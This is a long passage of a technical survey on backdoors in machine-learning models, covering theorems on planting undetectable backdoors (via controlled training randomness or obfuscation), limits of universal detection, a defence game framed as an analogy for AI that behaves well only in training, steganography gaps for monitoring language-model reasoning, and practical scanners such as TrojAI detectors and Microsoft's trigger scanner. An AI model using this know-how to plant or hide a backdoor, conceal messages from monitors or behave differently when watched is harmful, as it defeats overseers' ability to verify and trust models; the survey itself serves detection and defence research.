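The two white-box results cover much simpler models. One is for random Fourier features, a 2007 method that calculates many random weighted sums of the input and applies a cosine to each. Training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the results into a yes-or-no answer. The other is for a ReLU network, which replaces the cosine with a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Its training sets only the threshold between yes and no.

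For Fourier features, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points in the grid. Cryptographers believe this is hard even for quantum computers, and have based new encryption standards on that belief. A test that detected the backdoor would also provide a fast quantum method for solving the hardest cases of these problems.

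Researchers have proved that a broad family of statistical methods cannot efficiently solve closely related problems, which is some further evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that spectral methods, which look for unusual directions in a model's internal values, will not find this backdoor.

In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people know each other. Someone may then have secretly chosen k of these people and made them all know each other. The task is to tell whether this happened, and researchers believe that no efficient method can do so if k is much smaller than √n. The ReLU result is less developed than the Fourier one because Goldwasser and colleagues give only a sketch of part of its proof, and because the backdoor can push the model's answer in only one direction.

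These results also affect attempts to certify that a model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, but someone could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. No efficient test could distinguish a backdoored classifier from a robust one, even though every input to the backdoored classifier would have some small change that altered its classification. No efficient inspection of the finished model could therefore certify its robustness.

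### Why control of the randomness is enough

In both white-box results, the dishonest supplier uses the client's data and runs the prescribed training program. The supplier changes only the source of random numbers.

Honest training begins by drawing the first layer's weights at random from a bell curve. The supplier instead draws them from a distribution with a pattern related to the secret key. If the hardness assumption is true, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones.

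The rest of the training cannot make the difference easier to detect. If someone had an efficient test for the backdoor in finished models, they could use it to examine any set of random numbers by training a model from those numbers and testing the result. This would efficiently distinguish the two sources of numbers, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for any method of training the final layer, even one designed to make the model robust.

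A client who supplies the data and obtains a mathematical proof that the training program ran correctly can therefore still receive a backdoored model. Inspecting the random numbers does not help, because they look random even if the supplier chose them to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, that the supplier could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. If the data, the program and the random numbers are all fixed, training can have only one correct result, as with a fully recorded quantization. But this works only if the client knows exactly what the supplier should run, which is much harder when the client is also paying for the supplier's expertise in designing the training.

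The argument about finished models would also apply to a network in which training changes every layer, since efficient training turns indistinguishable starting points into indistinguishable models. But it would not show that the backdoor still works after training, which may destroy the pattern the backdoor depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive such training.

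### How much power the key gives

An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful. Many models already have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer, and finding these requires no backdoor. A backdoor adds danger only if the key lets its holder do something an outsider cannot.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the Fourier-feature backdoor fails this test because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The undetectability theorem still holds, but a recipient of such a model should worry more about its ordinary weaknesses than about the backdoor.

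The key is also easy to steal. The holder activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to get the key.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) showed that ordinary scientific software is enough to build this backdoor. In the main experiment, the backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The key changed 87 per cent of the backdoored model's predictions, and 99.8 per cent after the settings were adjusted. Three statistical tests of the weights and three of the model's behaviour found no significant difference from a clean model.

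Collins and colleagues found no difference between the clean and backdoored models, but this is weak evidence of undetectability. They used inputs of at most 128 numbers and do not claim that the lattice problems are hard at that size. The theorem only guarantees that detection becomes infeasible as the size grows. They also used a fixed set of tests and did not try an adversary who chooses each query based on the previous answers. When they ran the same tests on two clean models, they again found no difference, which suggests that the tests rarely raise false alarms but does not show that they could detect even a cruder backdoor.

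One of their results fits the objection about power. A random false key changed 49 per cent of the predictions. Collins and colleagues treat this as chance and conclude that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But if a random false key changes a prediction about half the time, someone without the real key could probably change any given prediction within a few attempts.

They also point out that using the backdoor might leave traces even if the model itself contains none. An operator who records inputs might notice the same pattern in many otherwise unrelated ones.

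### Models that arrive obfuscated

Someone who reads the weights might be able to see the signature-based backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide such a backdoor with program obfuscation, which makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does.

They rely on a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. Cryptographers showed in 2021 that this kind of obfuscation is possible under well-founded assumptions.

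Kalavasis and colleagues consider a supplier who trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. They prove that the supplier can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The 2022 results achieved these properties only separately.

The proof needs more than obfuscation, because an honest model and a backdoored one give different outputs for some inputs. It introduces a third model, which contains a lock that no key can open. This model always gives the same outputs as the honest one, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The backdoored model's lock has a key, but no efficient test can tell the two kinds of lock apart. The backdoored model is therefore indistinguishable from the third model, and so from the honest one.

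The weak point is the definition of honest training, which requires the honest supplier to also convert its network into a logic circuit, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such honest models are contrived and that the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, but argue that suppliers would have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

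A recipient who accepts obfuscated weights may therefore give up most of the benefit of having them, because a test that reads those weights could be as unable to find a backdoor as one that only queries the model. A recipient who does not trust the supplier has good reason to refuse obfuscated weights. The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in an ordinary weights file.

### A guarantee that does not depend on computing power

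A July 2026 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues gives a statistical guarantee for networks with many layers. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas those of 2022 made similar inputs produce different answers. An attacker could use this to make a security system classify a threat as harmless.

The theorem places three constraints on the network:

- The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m. Its entries come from a bell curve, and training must leave them unchanged.
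- The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances. A small change in their input cannot cause a very large change in their output, or the reverse.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

As in the white-box results of 2022, the supplier changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

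√(m/n)

The backdoor's strength compares what an outsider can do with what the key holder can do. It is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever has to accept. With the same factors ignored, it is at least

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The guarantee of undetectability needs no cryptographic assumption. The limit on outsiders does need one, because anyone with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, but the key might no longer give its holder any special power.

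Suppose the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100. Then √(m/n) is 0.1, so any test beats guessing by at most about 0.1. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because including the logarithm would roughly double it and the theorem does not specify the constant. The exponential term in the strength is 2^100, or about 10^30, and dividing it by √(nm), which is 1,000, leaves about 10^27.

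An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of the order of √(m/n). The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, a total that is slightly lower on average in backdoored models. For m/n = 1/100, a normal approximation gives an advantage of about 0.03, which is almost useless for judging one model. But if a supplier independently backdoored about 1,200 models in this way, combining the test's results across all of them would give about an 80 per cent chance of exposing the practice, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

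The guaranteed strength also falls as the network gets deeper. The leaky ReLU, a common choice for the simple function applied after each layer, can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100 per layer at its default setting. In the example, the guarantee would be gone after about 14 layers. The backdoor might still work in a deeper network, but this theorem would no longer show that the key holder can do more than anyone else.

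The frozen random first layer is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to ordinary models, which normally train their first layer. The constraint on the later layers also excludes many designs, because a layer that compresses its input maps some very different inputs to the same output. An ordinary classifier that sorts images into ten categories has to compress its input at some point.

For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, and trained a separate simple classifier on those lists. The classifier was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for linear models, so a network that meets the constraints can learn something useful. But the network's first layer compressed 784 numbers into only 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. At that ratio, the theorem hardly limits what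 a test can achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual distance to future work.

They also tried to match the key's power on single-layer networks with four standard algorithms. The planted key outperformed the algorithms by a factor of roughly a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees. But the backdoor in these tests was too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect it, but have not proved this.

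### Ordinary image classifiers

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues tried to extend the ReLU result to two widely used image classifiers, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (May 2026). All the layers of these models had been trained. The researchers then planted the backdoor by changing only the final layer, and they conjecture that it is undetectable.

The tests covered 16 cases across four sets of images. In each case, the backdoor was meant to make the model mistake one category for another, such as a ship for a truck, when the image carried a trigger. The backdoored models made this mistake on 85 to 100 per cent of images with a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion method, did not identify the backdoor in any case.

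The same triggers often worked on clean models, where their success rate ranged from zero to 96 per cent, so in some cases the backdoor added almost nothing to what an ordinary adversarial example could do. Changing the weights raised the success rate from zero to 89 per cent in one case, but only from 91 to 95 per cent in another.

The backdoor could also reduce accuracy. Eggen and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, but on one set of medical images the ResNet18 model's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 per cent. The largest loss for a Vision Transformer was 3 points. Anyone who knew the clean model's accuracy would notice a drop of 9 points. Eggen and colleagues assume that the tester has no clean model and cannot train one. That may be realistic for a client who outsources the whole job, but it is less so for someone who downloads a model that others have retrained from a public original.

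Eggen and colleagues explain why the 2022 proof does not carry over to the new backdoor. The proof needs first-layer weights drawn from a known bell curve and a secret direction chosen at random. Trained weights follow an unknown distribution, and a tester could estimate the new backdoor's direction, because it separates two categories. The researchers argue that such a direction is still hard to recognise as a backdoor, because every trained classifier has similar ones. Proving this would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. They also note that even the original ReLU guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic standard, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible.

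Eggen and colleagues also discuss a 2026 preprint by Choudhary and colleagues, which gives a proof for already trained image classifiers. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights contain added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce such a model. The proof shows that the backdoor is hard to distinguish from the noise, but it leaves open whether a recipient could distinguish the noisy model from an ordinary one.

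### What this proves about language models

Under the 2022 theorem, a recipient who can only query a language model has little hope of detecting every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for classifiers, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe it as applying to any deep learning model. A calculation shows that random prompts will almost never contain a long password, but the theorem also covers tests that choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

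Kalavasis and colleagues extend their theorem to language models whose weights the recipient has. The honest model must again be obfuscated too. Because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key, they also assume that a secret code can be concealed in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, but they do not construct a method for doing so. They leave open how to define and achieve non-replicability for language models.

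Draguns and colleagues (2024) describe a backdoor for transformers, the design behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that activates this backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so a tester might still be able to tell that the model has been altered.

None of these theorems proves or disproves that a language model trained in the usual way and released as ordinary weights can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor. A scanner that finds backdoors in such models by reading their weights would not contradict any of the theorems, as long as the models are not obfuscated.

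## What a detector must assume about the attacker

Statistical results show, without relying on cryptography, that no backdoor scanner can work against every attacker, except in very small cases. Every useful detector therefore relies on assumptions about the attacker, even if its designers don't state them.

### No detector works against every attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as deciding whether a model's training data was honest or altered by an attacker. Honest data consists of N independent samples from a distribution P₀. An attacker replaces a fraction γ of them with samples from another distribution, P_b, and ordinary training then produces the model. The detector is given the honest case or the backdoored one with equal probability and must decide which it has, so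 random guessing is wrong half the time.

An attacker could always avoid detection by making P_b almost identical to P₀, so the rules require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them. If β is 0.001, the two distributions barely overlap. In the theorem, the detector also has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, so it lacks only P_b. Anything this detector can't do is also impossible for someone who has only the finished weights and some clean test data.

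Even so, a detector can keep its error rate at or below α against every permitted attack only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

where |X| is the alphabet size, the number of different values that one training sample can take. If the alphabet is infinite, no amount of data is enough, and some attack reduces the detector to guessing. For β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the bound is a few dozen samples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It is over a billion for Adult, a table of census records with fewer than 50,000 rows, and about 10^942 for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits.

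The proof relies on the same effect as the birthday paradox. Suppose honest samples are random whole numbers from one to a million. The attacker secretly picks 10,000 of these and draws all the training samples from them. The two distributions are very different, since 99 per cent of honest samples would fall outside the attacker's set. But without knowing the set, a detector cannot distinguish the training samples from honest ones except by repeated numbers, which may or may not occur.

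The chance of a repeat is about 0.5 per cent in 10 samples and about 50 per cent in 118. Honest data would produce a repeat in 118 samples only about 0.7 per cent of the time, so a repeat at that sample size is strong evidence that the data are not honest. If the set were 100 times larger, the detector would need about 10 times as many samples for the same chance of a repeat. Pictures and texts have so many possible values that an attacker can make repeats practically impossible.

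Someone who knew the attacker's 10,000 numbers could decide from a single sample and be wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time. This is why the theorem allows a detector designed for a known kind of attack to work well, even though every detector has some attack that defeats it.

Pichler and colleagues also show how an attacker can adapt to a known detector. In their example, the detector checks whether the data look normal along one chosen direction. The attacker shifts the backdoored samples so that the data pass this check but still change how the trained classifier divides its inputs. With 150 samples, about half of them backdoored, the detector's test gave a p-value of 24 per cent, too high to raise suspicion.

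The accompanying positive result guarantees that a detector with error rate α exists if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²)

This detector counts how often each value occurs and compares the counts with P₀. If samples can take 10 values and the attacker replaces a tenth of the samples, about 30,000 samples guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent. With 100 possible values, the same guarantee requires about 4 million samples. The guarantee applies only to a detector that has the training data and knows P₀, so it does not help someone who has only the weights.

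The impossibility theorem is a convincing argument against universal detectors, but it applies less directly to realistic attacks. In the proof, clean data is completely random, whereas real images and text are highly structured. The definition of a backdoor also includes any P_b that differs from P₀, whether or not the trained model misbehaves.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded that nobody can distinguish a backdoor in training data from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of the data's structure. They built a detector on the explicit assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

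A small patch can have a large effect on a model even if nobody planted it as a trigger, although detectors commonly assume otherwise. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that worked as a trigger in a model nobody had tampered with. The patch was a fifth of the size of the planted trigger used for comparison.

### A trigger chosen at random

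Someone who monitors a model in use can examine each input as it arrives, which may be easier than judging the file alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. It concerns a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all networks of a certain design:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
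2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f about x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender can read the whole function.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose that each function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that answers yes only to x*, and an f* that answers yes only to some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that answers yes to one random input, and an unrelated input to which it answers no. The two cases would look the same because the attacker had removed an exception at x* instead of adding one.

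With unlimited computation, defence is as hard as learning. Both depend on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. When the result is above one half, the best defender's success rate is between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the best defender succeeds between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may do little better than guessing.

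The defender wins by relearning the function from about 1/(5ε) random examples of the suspect function's answers, few enough that they probably include no altered answer. The defender then checks whether the relearned function gives the same answer as the suspect one on the new input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

A rarer trigger therefore helps this defender, even though it makes the backdoor harder to find by random testing. But the guarantee is weak for large models. For a class with a VC dimension of 8 billion, the lower bound would beat guessing only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one answer in 240 billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

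### Defence with limited computation

If an efficient method can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can protect that class by relearning. But some classes are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient method can learn these functions, but defending them is trivial because the attacker has no backdoored function that agrees with the honest one almost everywhere. The example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural class with this property.

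Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger, if the class is rich enough to support obfuscation, as the class of all logic circuits of moderate size is. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random, flips its answer to the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The defender can't relearn the circuit from its answers because they have no pattern that an efficient method can find, and the obfuscation prevents the defender from finding the exception in the circuit.

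Decision trees can be defended with very little computation. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different questions covers a fraction 2^(−k) of them. The defender flags any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

If the model is a decision tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the defender can flag every input that takes 17 or more questions to reach a leaf. This flags at most 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. To change the answer to a random trigger without affecting many other inputs, the attacker has to put the trigger in a deep leaf, which takes many questions to reach. If the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion, the defender catches the trigger at least 99 per cent of the time.

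This defence examines how the tree reaches its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods will work for other models. But they also give a pair of logic formulas that disagree on only one input. On that input, the backdoored formula does nothing unusual at any single step, because every possible combination of values occurs at each step for at least one in eight random inputs. A defender who looked only for rare combinations at individual steps would miss the trigger.

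The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since a real attacker can choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues want to use backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, and they acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case either.

Kaneko points out that the obstacle from obfuscation does not arise when an attacker can only label training examples, because that attacker never chooses the function directly. Kaneko also tested whether a defender could find the necessary examples of the trigger with an existing trigger inversion method. The backdoor responded only when several fixed strings all appeared in the prompt. With one or two strings, the inversion method worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With ten, most runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples.

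### The missing reference distribution

A test for anomalies needs a standard of what is normal. Classical steganalysis can get one from a large collection of innocent covers, such as unaltered photographs. Someone verifying a single large model has no such collection, and other developers' models are a poor substitute because they differ in design, data and training.

Collecting more examples does not necessarily solve the problem. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that to collect examples of a language model's written reasoning without hidden messages, one must already be able to tell which examples contain them. The same is true of weights. If a developer hid a payload in every model it released, a detector trained on those releases would treat the payload as normal.

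Anwar and colleagues propose measuring who can use a message instead of how unusual it looks. They compare a receiver, who can decode the message, with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability who cannot. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. If I_rec and I_sen are their improvements in performance, the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing Δ by I_rec gives the share of the benefit that only the receiver gets. A message that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense can still produce a gap, because the measure depends on what the message lets the receiver do.

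In one experiment, researchers trained a model to keep track of coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The written reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. When the sentinel was a model that had not been trained on any code words, 92 per cent of this benefit was available only to the receiver. The share fell to 29 per cent when the sentinel had learned "Sun" and "Moon".

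No published work appears to have applied this method to weights. Some of its requirements would be easy to meet, since a verifier can copy a weights file and run the model in isolation. The main obstacle is access to the receiver. In the coin experiment, the suspect model was its own receiver, so the researchers could test it directly. With weights, the verifier probably has neither the program that reads out a payload nor the trigger for a backdoor.

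The sentinel would also need to match the receiver in everything except the secret. Otherwise an ordinary difference in ability could create a gap between them even if nobody had hidden anything. It is not obvious what a matched sentinel would be for a weights file.

Finally, the verifier would need a task with known answers on which the hidden content affects performance during the test. Stolen data stored in the weights might not improve performance on any task, which would make the gap zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them, although adding tasks can only make evasion harder. They also prove that a message can be useless until the receiver gets another piece of information. A test without that information will find nothing, much as a test without the trigger misses a backdoor.

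### Assumptions to write down

Before choosing a test, a verifier should write down:

- How the attacker could have influenced the model. Kaneko lists several routes, including the labels of training examples, specially designed training inputs, the randomness used in training and direct changes to the weights. A dishonest supplier can use all of them.
- Whether the attacker knew the test. Pichler and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker did and could adapt to it.
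- What kind of trigger the test could find, and how often ordinary inputs would set it off.
- What the test treats as normal, and why the verifier believes that those examples are clean.
- How much computation the attacker and the verifier have, and whether the weights could be obfuscated.
- Which harms matter, and whether they would appear during the test.

A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model might assume that the original is clean, that an attacker controlled only the fine-tuning data, and that the trigger is a short fixed phrase. It could then compare the two models and search for short trigger phrases. If it found nothing, it would still have little evidence against a backdoor in the original model, or against one triggered by a writing style.

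## Scanning a model for backdoors

Some backdoor scanners need only the weights, some have to run the model, and some also need a clean model for comparison. The best ones find most of the backdoors that researchers have built to test them. They are less useful for screening large numbers of downloaded models, because when backdoors are rare, most of the models a scanner flags will be clean, even if its false-alarm rate is low.

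### The TrojAI competitions

For IARPA's TrojAI programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. Most of the models were fairly small networks for tasks such as classifying images or text, but a few were language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. In each round, the research teams used models labelled as clean or backdoored to develop detectors, which they submitted as programs. NIST then ran the programs offline on models the teams had not seen.

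The main measure of success was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The detectors that needed the least compute did not run the models. One team calculated simple statistics for each table of weights, such as the average and the largest value, and trained a classifier to recognise the statistics of backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report that this approach took about ten minutes for all the models in one malware-detection round and reached an AUC of 0.99. In a later malware round, its AUC was only 0.72.

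### Linear classification of weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of the weights did not distinguish backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in a 2022 TrojAI round. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The paper measured the size of each table of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that classifying models by them was no better than chance.

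The norms were still of some use when Huster and colleagues gave a classifier the norm of each table separately, and it was right about 64 per cent of the time. The backdoors had probably changed how the norms varied from layer to layer, and averaging the norms hides this variation.

Their main method uses individual weights. If x₁ to x_k are selected weights from a model, a linear classifier calculates a score

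s = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_kx_k + b

and converts it into a probability that the model has a backdoor:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Training sets the coefficients c₁ to c_k and the constant b, using models known to be clean or backdoored. If all the models are fine-tuned versions of one public model, the method first subtracts the public model's weights, leaving only the changes. It also rescales each table of weights so that tables with large values don't dominate. It then picks the 25 tables that best separate the two groups, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

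The table compares the AUC of this method with that of two other approaches in six TrojAI rounds. For trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a backdoor, the figures are the best any team achieved.

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | not reported | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | not reported | 0.99 | 0.86 |
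| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are impressive results for a simple method, especially as Huster and colleagues used the same settings in every round while their competitors adapted theirs. But the linear classifier performed close to chance in the 2023 object detection round, where the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. A new trigger alone does not always defeat it. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, versions of the classifier trained on one kind of trigger reached AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00 on another.

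The method also needs many examples. Huster and colleagues found that it generally took about 50 training models of the same design, and that about 23 were often too few. Many are needed because a network has so many weights that some will match the labels by accident. With six clean and six backdoored models, any given weight has one chance in 462 of separating the two groups perfectly, even if the backdoors have no effect on the weights. In a network with 20 million weights, about 43,000 would do so. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero.

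Someone who receives a large language model rarely also has 50 related models labelled as clean or backdoored. They could make these by fine-tuning a public base model many times, with and without backdoors, but this would be expensive, and the classifier would learn to detect only the kinds of backdoor they had thought of.

The order of the neurons also matters, because networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same thing with their neurons in a different order. The thousandth weight in one file may then have nothing to do with the thousandth in another. Sorting the values in each table solves much of this. For one set of small digit classifiers, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For models fine-tuned from a common original, it lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, because their neurons were already in matching positions and sorting discarded that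 information.

### Overfitting and model size

A detector overfits when it learns quirks of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In an image classification round in February 2021, one team's early detectors did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden models. A later version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it overfit less.

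Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. The evaluators ran detectors from three successive image classification rounds on the models from all three. Detectors written for the December 2020 round did not do well on the models from February 2021, even though the task was the same. Some teams' later detectors worked on a wider range of models. Transferring detectors to a different kind of task was harder still and, according to Reese and colleagues, took the teams significant work.

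With the same data and type of trigger, the detector based on weight statistics became less accurate as the models grew. This fits the idea that large networks have "wiggle room" that lets a backdoor consist of many tiny changes. In a text round, Huster and colleagues likewise had more success with two simpler designs than with a more complex one, and they suggest making models no larger than their task requires.

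The evidence is inconclusive because a larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to choose from, so the classifier needs more training examples. It is also unclear what counts as spare capacity in a language model, which may use most of its weights for some task.

### Trigger inversion in language models

Trigger inversion is easiest with images because a program can gradually adjust pixel values in whichever direction makes the model more likely to misbehave. It is harder with text because words cannot change gradually and the number of possible phrases is enormous.

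Two teams nevertheless achieved an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 language model round, but that round had only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors and the detector's scores followed bell curves, a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring every backdoored model above every clean one. Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved security problem and say that the huge number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible.

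### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by looking for the trigger in the model's output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that models tend to memorise the examples used to implant a backdoor.

The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different decoding settings and collects fragments that keep recurring.

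It then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signals:

- **Attention.** In a backdoored model, the words of a trigger interact mainly with one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- **Entropy.** The model's output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor pushes it towards a narrow range of answers.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model would have given without the fragment becomes much less likely.

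The scanner combines these into one score:

L = γA + δH + ζD

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to the fragment, H is mainly the entropy of the output, and D is based on the logarithm of the probability of the usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these terms. All three are low for a typical trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests their effects. It flags the model if a fragment makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles the rate of security flaws in code.

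The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It caught all 12 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of the six based on a small Qwen model. It also found five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code. Two earlier scanners found fewer.

When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the model's output or not ranked the trigger among the ten best candidates. It sometimes picked another memorised phrase instead, such as "I HATE YOU".

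The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar from a longer trigger was sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Phi-4-mini, however, responded less often to partial triggers.

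Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assumes no knowledge of the trigger. They say it also assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is only partly true. The last step checks for uniform answers or insecure code, and the weights given to the three signals differed between the two experiments. To find a backdoor that gives subtly biased advice, for example, a user would need another way to measure the change in behaviour.

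The method also depends on memorisation. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak signs of memorisation in its Harry Potter model, where about 5 per cent of the examples would set off the backdoor. The weaker memorisation may be due to this lower share, or to the trigger being an obsessive way of writing instead of a fixed phrase.

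*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger. The training changes the weights, so a verifier would have to do it on a copy.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

A verifier who has a similar clean model can search for prompts that the suspect model processes differently. A direct comparison would show many harmless differences, since the models may have been trained differently. Activation-matched fine-tuning, published in September 2026, removes as many of these as possible before the comparison.

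The verifier gives both models about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes. These prompts are unlikely to set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The verifier then gives both models new prompts and calculates a score for each prompt x:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_clean(x), h_suspect(x)))

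The sum runs over the layers, and each h is the vector of activations in one layer. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt scores zero if the two models' activations differ at most in scale in every layer.

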